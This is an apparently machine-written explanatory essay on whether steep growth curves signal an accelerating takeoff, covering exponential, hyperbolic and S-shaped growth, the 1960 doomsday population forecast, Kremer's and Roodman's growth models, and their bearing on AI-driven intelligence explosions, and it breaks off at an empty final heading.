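# Whether steep growth curves in technology show an accelerating takeoff

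## What the curves are and what is claimed from them

A hockey-stick curve is a line on a chart that stays almost flat for a long time and then turns sharply upward. The name describes the line's shape rather than a particular mathematical law, and several quite different kinds of growth produce that shape. Charts of world population, economic output, computing power and, lately, the abilities of AI systems all have it. Some readers take it as the sign of a takeoff, a period in which progress becomes much faster than before because its results help produce more progress. Some of them also expect the takeoff to bring abundance for everyone.

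Economics students learn early about "hockey stick curves", which CORE Econ's *History's income hockey sticks*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats as an ordinary technical term. The best-known chart of this kind opens CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* and shows GDP per person (the value of what a country produces in a year, divided by its population) in five countries from 1000 to 2018. All five lines stay below 3,000 dollars until the 1800s. By 2018, GDP per person was about 38,000 dollars in Britain and Japan, 36,000 in Italy, 19,000 in China and 7,000 in India.

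### The apparent knee

Sometimes the percentage growth rate did not change at the bend in such a chart, because growth at a constant percentage rate (exponential growth) always looks like a hockey stick on an ordinary axis.

A quantity that doubles every ten years from 1900 grows at a constant rate, and by 2000 it is 1,024 times its original size. On a chart that runs from 1900 to 2000, its 1950 value reaches only 3 percent of the chart's height, so the first half of the century looks flat, and half of the total rise falls in the 1990s. A reader looking for the "knee" might place it where the line becomes steeper than 45 degrees in a square frame, which happens in 1972. The same rule puts the knee in 1932 if the chart stops in 1950 and in 2016 if it runs to 2050, even though the growth rate is the same in all three charts.

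The inventor Ray Kurzweil had written of a knee beyond which exponential growth turns explosive. *Singularity is near*, a 2005 blog post, objected that exponential curves have no knees. It added that the apparent knee always sits near the right-hand edge of the graph, so every viewer thinks it has only just passed. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the same point in an essay on his site The Technium, arguing that somebody who drew the graph in 1800 would have concluded that the great turn was due in 1800.

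A logarithmic axis removes the illusion by turning exponential growth into a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Equal distances on this axis, which economists call a "ratio scale", stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Faster-than-exponential growth still bends upward, and slower growth bends towards the horizontal. MathBench's teaching page *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* works through the parabola y = x², whose values of 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 look steep on an ordinary axis. The factor from each value to the next falls from 4 to 2.25, 1.78, 1.56 and 1.44, so the parabola grows more slowly than an exponential that starts with the same factor.

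Our World in Data's *History's hockey stick* redraws the income chart on a logarithmic axis, where the curve must still bend. British income per person rose from under 3,000 dollars in 1800 to 38,000 in 2018, or by at least 1.2 percent a year. If it had grown at that rate since the year 1000, the average Briton in that year would have lived on less than 30 cents. So no single exponential fits all ten centuries, and the growth rate did rise. But a rise from nearly zero to one or two percent is far from a growth rate that climbs without limit. Less of the steepening remains on the logarithmic axis in CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, which charts South Korea, China and India since 1960. All three countries show sustained growth, and the lines for China and India become only a bit steeper.

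Even a reader who asks for the logarithmic version of a curve can be misled, because the unit may already be a logarithm. The philosopher Toby Ord gives chess as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the standard rating. But Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On that measure the same programs have improved exponentially, and both descriptions are correct.

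### Growth below, at and above the exponential

One equation covers most of the curves that people argue about:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the size of the quantity, t is time, k is a constant that scales the speed of growth, and r is the growth exponent, which sets how strongly current size affects further growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). Whether that rate rises, falls or stays constant as A grows depends only on r.

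With r below 1, the percentage rate falls as the quantity grows, and growth is slower than exponential. Writing A₀ for the size at the start, the solution is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

which is a straight line for r = 0 and a parabola for r = 1/2. With r equal to 1, the rate stays at k for ever and the solution is the exponential, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), with a doubling time of 0.69/k. With r above 1, the percentage rate rises as a power of the quantity's own size. This is hyperbolic growth:

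A(t) = 1 / [A₀^(−(r−1)) − (r−1)kt]^(1/(r−1))

The expression in square brackets shrinks as time passes, and when it reaches zero A is infinite. That happens at a definite date, the finite-time singularity:

t* = 1/((r−1)kA₀^(r−1))

Ord explains where such a date comes from. The quantity takes time dA/(kA^r) to grow by a small step dA. Adding up these times for every step from A₀ to infinity gives the total time. For r = 1 the sum is infinite, so exponential growth never reaches infinity. For any r above 1, the later steps take so little time that the sum is finite.

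A numerical example with three values of r shows the difference. In each case, the quantity starts at A = 1 and grows at first by 10 percent a year (k = 0.1, compounding continuously).

| Years | Slower than exponential (r = 1/2) | Exponential (r = 1) | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

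The exponential doubles every 6.9 years. The hyperbola first doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into ten years. Its growth rate is 20 percent when A is 2 and 1,000 percent when A is 100. For much of the decade, though, the two curves are hard to tell apart. After three years the hyperbola is at 1.43 and the exponential at 1.35, a gap that a modest measurement error could hide.

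The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to the exponent r. With the same starting value and the same initial growth rate of 10 percent a year, the singularity comes after 5 years if r = 3, 20 years if r = 1.5 and 100 years if r = 1.1. A date predicted by fitting a hyperbola to rough data therefore depends on an estimate of r that the data may barely constrain.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Physicists usually take a singularity in a model to mark where the model must fail. He suggests reading these equations the same way, which would mean that something they leave out has to take over before t*.

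Nor does every growth rate that rises without limit lead to a singular date. The equation dA/dt = A log A, started above A = 1, gives superexponential growth, but its sum of step times has no limit, so A stays finite at every date. Ord's more practical example is a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Many readers would call that hyperbolic. Continued, the pattern gives roughly e^(0.05t²), which is extremely fast and has no singularity. (Feedback that goes round in separate steps, as from one AI system to its successor, makes a singularity harder still to reach.)

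### The S-curve

Real growth runs into limits. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a product runs out of customers. The simplest equation with a limit in it is the logistic one,

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is the ceiling. While A is a small fraction of K the second term hardly matters and the growth is as good as exponential. Later the second term catches up with the first, and the curve levels off in the shape of a stretched S.

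Early data rarely show whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve. If A again starts at 1 and k is 0.1, then after twenty years the exponential has reached 7.4, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 has reached 7.3, and one with a ceiling of 100 has reached 6.9. After seventy years the three values are 1,097, 523 and 92. An exponential with a growth rate of 9.7 percent fits the first twenty years of the S-curve with the ceiling of 100 to within 1.5 percent, but that fit gives no information about the ceiling.

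Theodore Modis, who makes forecasts with S-curves, draws a much stronger conclusion. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argues that every exponential representing a real growth process is part of some S-curve, and that the point where growth begins to look explosive can be no higher than about 13 percent of the way to the ceiling. In a longer chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he infers that the growth still to come after Kurzweil's knee is only about ten times the growth already achieved. The premise about ceilings is hard to dispute. The factor of ten is easier to dispute, because it requires the visible knee to be at a fixed place on the S-curve, and the knee's position depends on how the chart is framed. A process a thousandth of the way to its ceiling shows as clear a knee as one a tenth of the way there.

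A ceiling can end hyperbolic growth too. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expect frictions in any finite system to bend the curve into an S well before the singularity. They add that nobody knows where those frictions set in for AI systems that automate AI research. Ord answers the ceiling objection by arguing that a model need not hold forever to be useful. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude up, a hyperbola may describe only a short time and still cover an enormous range of sizes. Commenters under the LessWrong post *All exponentials are eventually s curves* had a similar exchange. One called any growth model without an end in it inadequate, and the reply was that a forecaster can decline to forecast beyond a certain date. That reply seems fair for a forecast of the next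 few years, but no help to someone who wants to extrapolate to a takeoff.

### How acceleration came to mean a takeoff

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage is only Ulam's summary of the conversation, and it gives no quantity, growth rate or date. Von Neumann's own writing on acceleration was worried. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) wrote that the industrial revolution had always had more territory to expand into, and that this safety margin was now gone.

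Seven years after the obituary, Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

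Good's argument doesn't use a growth curve. It also doesn't specify how much each improvement helps with the next, which is the most important quantity in the equation. If successive machines are better by 10 percent, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, every machine designs a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. An explosion requires returns that don't shrink like this, which Good assumed without argument.

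Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the hardware curve with Good's feedback mechanism. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and largely on that basis Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. From then on, more intelligent beings would create still more intelligent ones on an ever shorter time scale. Vinge called this an "exponential runaway", though steadily shorter intervals indicate superexponential growth. The hardware trend dates only the arrival of the first such machine, and the acceleration afterwards comes entirely from Good's feedback. Vinge also acknowledged that designers might prove unable to automate the growing complexity of their own work, in which case the forecast would fail and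 the hardware curves would begin to level off early in the twenty-first century.

These claims don't require any quantity to become infinite. For Vinge, the singularity is the point where our models of the future stop working. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, similarly compares it to the horizon of a black hole, which an outsider can hardly see past. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use the word for almost any rapid AI takeoff, whether or not the mathematics contains a singularity.

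### Three claims that need separate evidence

Someone who predicts a takeoff into abundance from a steep curve is claiming that the growth is superexponential, that it will last long enough to transform the world, and that the result will be good for people in general. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

Evidence for superexponential growth has to come from the growth rate, not the height of the curve. The rate should keep rising over many doublings, and a known feedback should be driving the rise. Even then, Ord warns against certainty, because whether growth runs to a singularity depends on how speed relates to size over the entire range, including sizes nobody has observed yet. An exponent above 1 measured over part of that range is limited evidence for a singularity.

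Growth can transform the world without being superexponential. Continuous growth at 10 percent a year for a century multiplies a quantity 22,000 times. Ord observes that if AI made AI research run ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress with no change in the shape of the curve. Superexponential growth can also stop before it produces much change. If the hyperbola in the table stopped at A = 3, the quantity would only have tripled, in less than seven years. The quantity on the chart also has to be one that matters. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that computing power must grow exponentially just to keep AI capabilities rising linearly.

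The growth equation has no term for who gets what, so it can't show whether people in general would gain. GDP per person is an average. If ten people each earn 1 and one of them comes to earn 91, average income rises tenfold even though the other nine earn no more than before. Predicting a common-good future, in which the gains are widely shared and people keep a say over how they are used, requires evidence about wages, ownership and political power. Neither Good nor Vinge, who started the takeoff idea, treated a good outcome as settled. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He put its value at perhaps a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain". Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race among the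 possible results, and thought there might be worse.

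## World population and the doomsday date of 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to date a singularity from real data used world population estimates. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, a short paper in the journal *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of these estimates. Their curve became infinite on the date in the title. That date has now passed, so anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome. Economists have also explained in some detail why population growth should have been hyperbolic, and few other steep curves have such an explanation.

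### The formula of 1960

Demographers usually assumed that crowding slows growth and bends it into an S-curve, as roughly happens with fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people are different because they communicate and so can form coalitions. In their view, a large coalition can protect its members from nature instead of leaving them to compete with one another, so more people could mean better living conditions and faster growth. The three researchers therefore let the growth rate rise as a power of the population, which gives a hyperbola.

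They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1960, and left out those that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit then gave them the population N in the year t:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The decimal .87 does fall on 13 November, but the date had a standard error of 5.5 years, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was mostly a joke. The power 0.99 corresponds to a growth exponent of r = 1 + 1/0.99, or about 2.01, so the relative growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population.

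The curve typically differed from the estimates then in print by about 7 percent, but it fits later estimates less well. For the year 1, the formula gives 95 million people, while DeLong (1998) gives 170 million. Worldometer gives 200 million and mentions estimates as high as 600 million. For the year 1000, the formula gives 187 million, compared with DeLong's 265 million.

As a kind of backtest, the paper also estimated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This suggests the pattern was fairly stable, but the test compares each ruler's date with the date fitted in 1960, not with anything that happened. The same curve, extended backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, before the universe existed.

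Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that technology had fed a growing population for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. They predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

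### The forecast and the outcome

The table compares the formula with the UN's mid-year estimates, as reported in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). The formula's growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Formula's growth rate (% a year) | UN growth rate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
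| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 3.75 | 1.35 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 15.5 | 0.90 |

For three decades the formula's forecasts were, if anything, too low. Those for the 1970s and 1980s came closer than many demographers' forecasts, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Interpolating between the UN figures suggests that population fell below the formula's forecast near the end of 1993. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern for a similar date, around 1993. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still above the forecast in 1994, the halfway point.

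Growth rates showed the slowdown much earlier than population totals did. World population growth peaked in 1963, at 2.3 percent a year by Our World in Data's figures, and dropped below the formula's rate between 1970 and 1975. Because the population was already above the formula's curve by then, it stayed above it for roughly another twenty years. Someone who compared only the totals in 1990 would have thought the forecast was still holding, long after the acceleration had ended.

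The formula gives a world population of 205 billion for 1 January 2026. Worldometer's count on 26 July was 8.305 billion, rising by about 70 million a year, which implies roughly 8.33 billion on 13 November. Some anniversary reports, including the one from UA.News, wrongly described the failed model as exponential. An exponential model would have done well. Growth from the actual 1960 population at 1.49 percent a year, the formula's own rate for 1960, leads to 8.1 billion on the doomsday date, less than 3 percent off. This accuracy was partly luck, since the true rate first climbed above 2 percent and then fell below 1 percent.

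Demographers now expect population growth to end. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the current edition, puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Its medium projection is that population will peak at 10.29 billion in 2084 and fall to 10.18 billion by 2100. In a paper covered by Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an earlier peak of about nine billion around 2056. They argue that the UN has not fully captured recent falls in births in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines.

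### Kremer's account of the acceleration

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot said little about how a larger coalition would raise the growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer later offered a more definite mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). As Collins (2013) explains in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, Kremer combined two propositions: more people have more ideas, and in a poor farming world technology limits how many people can live.

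The first proposition rests on a peculiarity of ideas, which economists call nonrivalry. If one farmer uses a plough, a neighbour can't use it at the same moment, but both can use the idea of a plough. Suppose that everybody has the same small chance of thinking of something useful. A population twice as large then produces twice as many ideas, and all of its members can use all of them. In the simplest version, the level of technology A therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to population:

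(dA/dt)/A = cN

where c measures how inventive people are.

The second proposition assumes that the amount of land is fixed. With technology A and population N, total output is AN^α, where α is between 0 and 1 because each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A/N^(1−α), which rises with better technology and falls with crowding. When it rises above the subsistence level, more children survive and population grows until output per person is back at subsistence. Thomas Malthus described this mechanism. It keeps N^(1−α) proportional to A, so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is one half, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually feeds about 2 percent more people.

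Putting the two together gives

dN/dt = [c/(1−α)]N²

This is hyperbolic growth with r = 2, almost exactly the value that the doomsday paper had found by fitting a curve. r is exactly 2 only if doubling the population doubles the rate of progress. If many people hit on the same ideas and the rate rises only with the square root of population, r is 1.5, and growth is still hyperbolic.

In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Ashraf and Galor tested the Malthusian half of the argument by comparing countries whose land differed for reasons outside their inhabitants' control. In 1500, countries with more productive land had denser populations but about the same income per person, as Malthus would have predicted.

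The evidence for the whole loop is rougher. DeLong reports Kremer's finding that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population up to 1950. DeLong's population totals imply average growth of 0.21 percent a year from 1500 to 1750, 0.51 percent from 1750 to 1850 and 0.81 percent from 1850 to 1900, which fits the pattern reasonably well. But they also imply growth of 0.12 percent a year in the last millennium BC and only 0.04 percent in the next millennium, even though the later one began with over three times as many people.

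Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because better technology supports more people, so the two would rise together even if extra people contributed no ideas. Kremer therefore looked for populations whose sizes differed for some other reason, and found them in what he called a natural experiment. Around 12,000 years ago, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and some smaller islands, so people in each place had to rely on their own inventions. If the theory is right, technology should have advanced faster in the regions with more land, and so more people.

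Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* and Collins, in *More people, more ideas*, quote Kremer's findings for about 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact. The Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with agriculture, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australia, populated by hunters and gatherers, was third. Tasmania, slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower, fire-making and bone needles. The last inhabitants of nearby Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, had died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

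The order is exactly what the theory predicts, and comparing regions separates cause from effect much better than a world total can. But there are only five cases, and the regions differed in much besides population size, including climate and the plants and animals available for farming. Kremer's equation also doesn't fully account for the two smallest cases, because in it a small population progresses slowly but never goes backwards. Tasmania's settlers arrived with sophisticated toolmaking skills, according to Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes*. The article describes a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who concluded that the island's population at some point became too small to pass on complex skills. The regional evidence is therefore stronger support for the general claim that population size affects technology than for the specific exponent of 2.

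### Fewer children in a richer world

Kremer's loop works only if extra output leads to more people. For most of history it did, but once technology improved faster than the population grew, income per person began to rise. As people became richer, they had fewer children, which demographers call the demographic transition. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2026, according to UN figures in Statistics Times. About 143 million children were born in 1990 and 132 million in 2026, although the world had three billion more people by then.

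Income can't be the whole explanation. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find very low fertility in middle-income countries too, with 1.01 children per woman in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand in 2025. They consider housing costs, changing norms and smartphones, among other causes, and think none is sufficient alone. Whatever the cause, the consequence for Kremer's loop is the same. Technology kept improving, but the gains raised incomes and no longer made the number of potential inventors grow faster.

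Biological limits would have ended the hyperbolic growth soon afterwards anyway. In 1950 there were 37 births per 1,000 people, which would increase the population by 3.7 percent a year if nobody died. The formula required faster growth than that from 2000 onwards, reaching 15.5 percent a year by 2020.

The doomsday forecast failed even though its curve fitted the data and had a plausible mechanism behind it, with some independent support. Most people were poor for nearly all of those two thousand years, so the fit could test the link between output and births only under poverty. It gave almost no information about how many children rich parents would have. Birth rates in the most advanced countries had begun to fall before the world's did, and in Britain the hyperbolic pattern had faded by about 1900. A forecaster who examined the link between income and births in those countries would have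 found a reason for doubt that did not show up in the world total.

Von Foerster and his colleagues said that births had to fall, but they expected this to take something like legislation or heavy taxes on large families, and they called the task extraordinarily difficult. Global fertility has since fallen to roughly the level they recommended without any worldwide control mechanism.

### The cancelled singularity

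In a 2019 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander applied this history to the economy. For thousands of years, with interruptions, world output had taken less and less time to double, a trend that would have reached infinity in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling times stopped shrinking. Alexander argues that hyperbolic economic growth had depended on hyperbolic population growth, so the singularity "got cancelled" when population growth stopped accelerating.

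On his account, the Industrial Revolution replaced only part of the old loop, in which more wealth meant more food, more people and eventually more inventors. A tractor does the work of many farmhands, so machines could make up for some of the missing people, but they couldn't invent things. Wealth could now send a larger share of people to university, but it no longer made the population grow ever faster.

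Alexander labels much of this very speculative and credits most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. One reader objected that Alexander's main chart plots doubling times against the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic axis, which stretches out the most recent decades. When the reader counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead, the latest points moved closer together and a straight line nearly passed through them, so much of the apparent break disappeared. Alexander replied with a version by Christiano that uses the size of the economy instead of the date and shows the same break. That seems a good answer to the complaint about the axis, but it doesn't address another of the reader's complaints, that the chart leaves out several awkward data points, including those around the year 0 and periods when the economy shrank.

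1960 is also too exact a date for the end of the acceleration. Population growth was still above the formula's rate in 1970, and the number of researchers kept rising afterwards because a growing share of people went into research. Alexander acknowledges the rise in researchers and adds that discoveries may be getting harder to make. If so, the acceleration ended for more than one reason, and restoring the supply of researchers might not be enough to restart it.

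Still, his essay ends by describing how the singularity could return. AI systems that do research would again turn money into researchers, without the delays of pregnancy, childhood and school. They would not need to be much smarter than people. Alexander argues that as long as the computing power available for research grew with the economy, discoveries would pay for more machine researchers, and growth could become hyperbolic again until it met another bottleneck. In Kremer's equation, N would then count machines as well as people, and the step that failed in the twentieth century would depend on investment rather than on how many children people have.

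## World output since 10,000 BCE

World population growth stopped accelerating, but Kremer's loop depends on ideas, and a richer world can produce more of them by funding schools, laboratories and machines as well as by having more people. Hyperbolic growth might therefore still appear in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. The most thorough attempt to look for it is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) by David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Roodman built a series that rises from 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BCE to 73.6 trillion in 2019, at 1990 prices. In his model, output goes to infinity, with a median date of 2047. The version of the paper posted in May 2026 still uses data ending in 2019.

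### A growth rate that depends on size and luck

Von Foerster and his colleagues drew a smooth curve through their data and treated every gap between curve and estimate as a separate error. In real history such gaps have consequences. A plague that makes the world poorer also leaves fewer people and less money for invention, so growth may stay slower for generations. Roodman wanted an equation in which shocks carry forward like this, and he adapted one from financial mathematics:

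dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is world output in billions of dollars and t is time in years. The term with s is the hyperbolic part, the same as kA^r with r = 1 + B. The term with δ allows for steady losses, such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills. The last term adds a random shock, dW, at every instant, scaled by σ. Without the shocks, the percentage growth rate is sY^B + δ, which rises with output if B is above zero.

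Roodman chose the parameter values that make each observation as likely as possible, given the observation before it. His preferred estimate of B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049, so r is about 1.55. That is well below the 2 that von Foerster and Kremer found for population, but any r above 1 leads to a singularity. With r at 1.55, each doubling of output should take about 32 percent less time than the one before.

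Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion to the paper, uses a small example to explain why an economy might behave this way. Output equals technology multiplied by a bundle of ordinary inputs (labour, capital and skills). Both start at 1, so output is 1. Over the first generation, people invest enough to add 1 to each, and output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which adds 4 to each and raises output to 6 × 6 = 36. In the third generation, output reaches 42 × 42 = 1,764. Had technology stayed at 1, output would only have doubled in each generation.

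The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Roodman therefore argues that economists assume steady growth in such models rather than derive it. This is a good answer to anyone who treats steady growth as the default, but it doesn't show that real economies can keep buying better technology on the terms his example assumes.

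### The fit and the date

To test the equation, Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories, all starting from the output of 10,000 BCE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories. Chance greatly affects when the simulated histories take off. One of the paths he plots does so before 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. A statistical test also firmly rejects a constant average growth rate over the whole 12,000 years.

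When the projection starts from actual output in 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, plus or minus 16 years at 95 percent confidence. This range covers uncertainty about the median, not the full spread of possible dates. The estimated probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

That last number is not a reliable estimate of the real-world probability. When Roodman fitted the same equation to world population up to 2019, it made a population explosion just as certain, with a median date of 2175, even though population growth had been slowing for half a century by 2019. The equation has no term for a feedback that stops working, so once the estimate of B is clearly above zero, an explosion becomes nearly certain almost automatically.

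The projected date of the explosion is also uncertain because it depends on the data used. Roodman's four main versions, which differ in how far back the data go and how many recent years they include, give medians of 2041, 2047, 2060 and 2073. When he ended the preferred series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moved it to 2047.

This is because growth stopped speeding up. The table compares the growth rate that Roodman's equation implies at the start of each period with the average growth rate in his data over that period.

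| Period | Output at start (billion 1990 dollars) | Growth implied by the equation (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 78 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1700–1820 | 397 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 0.71 | 2.09 |
| 1960–1970 | 8,407 | 2.15 | 4.92 |
| 1980–1990 | 20,026 | 3.48 | 3.04 |
| 2000–2010 | 36,806 | 4.87 | 3.78 |
| 2010–2019 | 53,704 | 6.00 | 3.51 |

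Growth was much faster than the equation predicts during industrialisation and slower than it predicts after 1980. Roodman found the same pattern with a stricter test. He fitted the model only to the data before each date, then checked where the next observation fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. From 1960 the percentiles fall steadily, and the four observations since 1990 are all low. High and low observations come in long runs, whereas the model implies that they should occur in random order, and the preferred version fails a formal test of that randomness.

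The last three doublings of world output also show the slowdown. Output doubled from 1962 to 1977, again by 2000, and again by 2019, taking about 15, 23 and 19 years. With r at 1.55, the second and third doublings should have taken only about 10 and 7 years.

The fitted shocks are so large that the recent four decades of slow and very steady growth still fall inside the predicted distribution, as a fairly ordinary run of bad luck. At the 2019 level of output, the shocks have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year, whereas annual growth in Roodman's series has stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent since 1950. Roodman admits that he chose the form of the random term partly because it made the equation solvable, and that it may not accurately reflect how random economic history has been.

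By 2019 the equation implied growth of 7.1 percent a year, about twice the actual rate. This gap is much of the reason the 2047 date is so early. Without the shocks, the formula for t* puts the singularity about 25 years after 2019. With the same exponent but the growth rate of the 2010s, the formula puts it 52 years after 2019, around 2071.

### Explosion or collapse

Like Ord, Roodman takes the model's infinite output as a sign that it leaves something out. In his equation, every improvement spreads through the world at once, but real inventions take time to adopt. With those delays, output would become enormous rather than infinite. He considers AI the most plausible route to growth on that scale. The equation also leaves out how people change their investment and behaviour as their circumstances change.

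Of the factors left out of the model, Roodman explores natural resources furthest. In a larger model with several inputs, he added a stock of resources that renews slowly and that production uses up. At first, the renewal brings the economic explosion forward by about a thousand years. But production then grows so fast that the resources run out, and output falls to zero almost at once. Roodman hopes this outcome is unrealistic, partly because people might respond to the shortage. He chose the rates of renewal and depletion for illustration, so the simulation doesn't predict the date or probability of a collapse.

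This model reproduces the historical acceleration without reaching infinity, so it avoids the objection that accelerating models lead to an impossible result. Roodman concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could soar, crash or do each in turn. Growth in the leading economies over the last two centuries then looks less like a natural state to which they must return. That conclusion holds only if the growth rate still depends on size, which the figures since 1980 put in doubt.

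### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Twenty years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had read much the same history in another way. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, was asking whether a longer view of economic history could justify the high share prices of the time. He treated the past two million years as a few periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. His estimates of the doubling times are:

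- hunting: 224,000 years
- farming: 909 years
- industry: 6.3 years

In the simplest version of the model, total output is a sum of exponentials. All the modes are present from the beginning, but the faster ones start out too small to notice. An activity that makes up a millionth of the economy and doubles every 6.3 years grows as large as everything else in about 126 years. The growth rate of the total then jumps, although no part of the economy has changed its own rate. Roodman points out that, oddly, this means the seeds of industry must already have been growing among our ape-like ancestors.

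World output has never doubled in 6.3 years, Hanson's doubling time for the industrial mode. Even between 1950 and 1973, the fastest period in Roodman's series, it doubled only about every 14.5 years. Hanson's preferred formula has industry take over gradually, so the 6.3 years describes the industrial mode itself, not the world economy during the transition. The slow growth of recent decades therefore fits Hanson's model poorly too.

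Output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought the record weakly suggested that such a mode might appear within a century. The evidence is weak because three modes give only two jumps to generalise from.

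The earliest mode also has the worst data. Hanson relied mainly on DeLong's output series, but for the remote past he preferred other population estimates, including one of half a million people between 500,000 and a million years ago. Roodman checked the source and found that its figures for land area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. Kenneth Weiss, who made the estimate, readily accepted that there was probably a mistake.

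Roodman notes that a history made of exponentials doesn't rule out a singularity. If each growth mode lasts for eight doublings and the next is 144 times as fast, a mode with a doubling time of 16 days would end in about four months, and its successor in less than a day. Infinitely many modes would then fit into a finite time. To avoid the singularity, new modes would have to stop appearing, and past growth figures can't show whether they will.

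### The quality of the ancient figures

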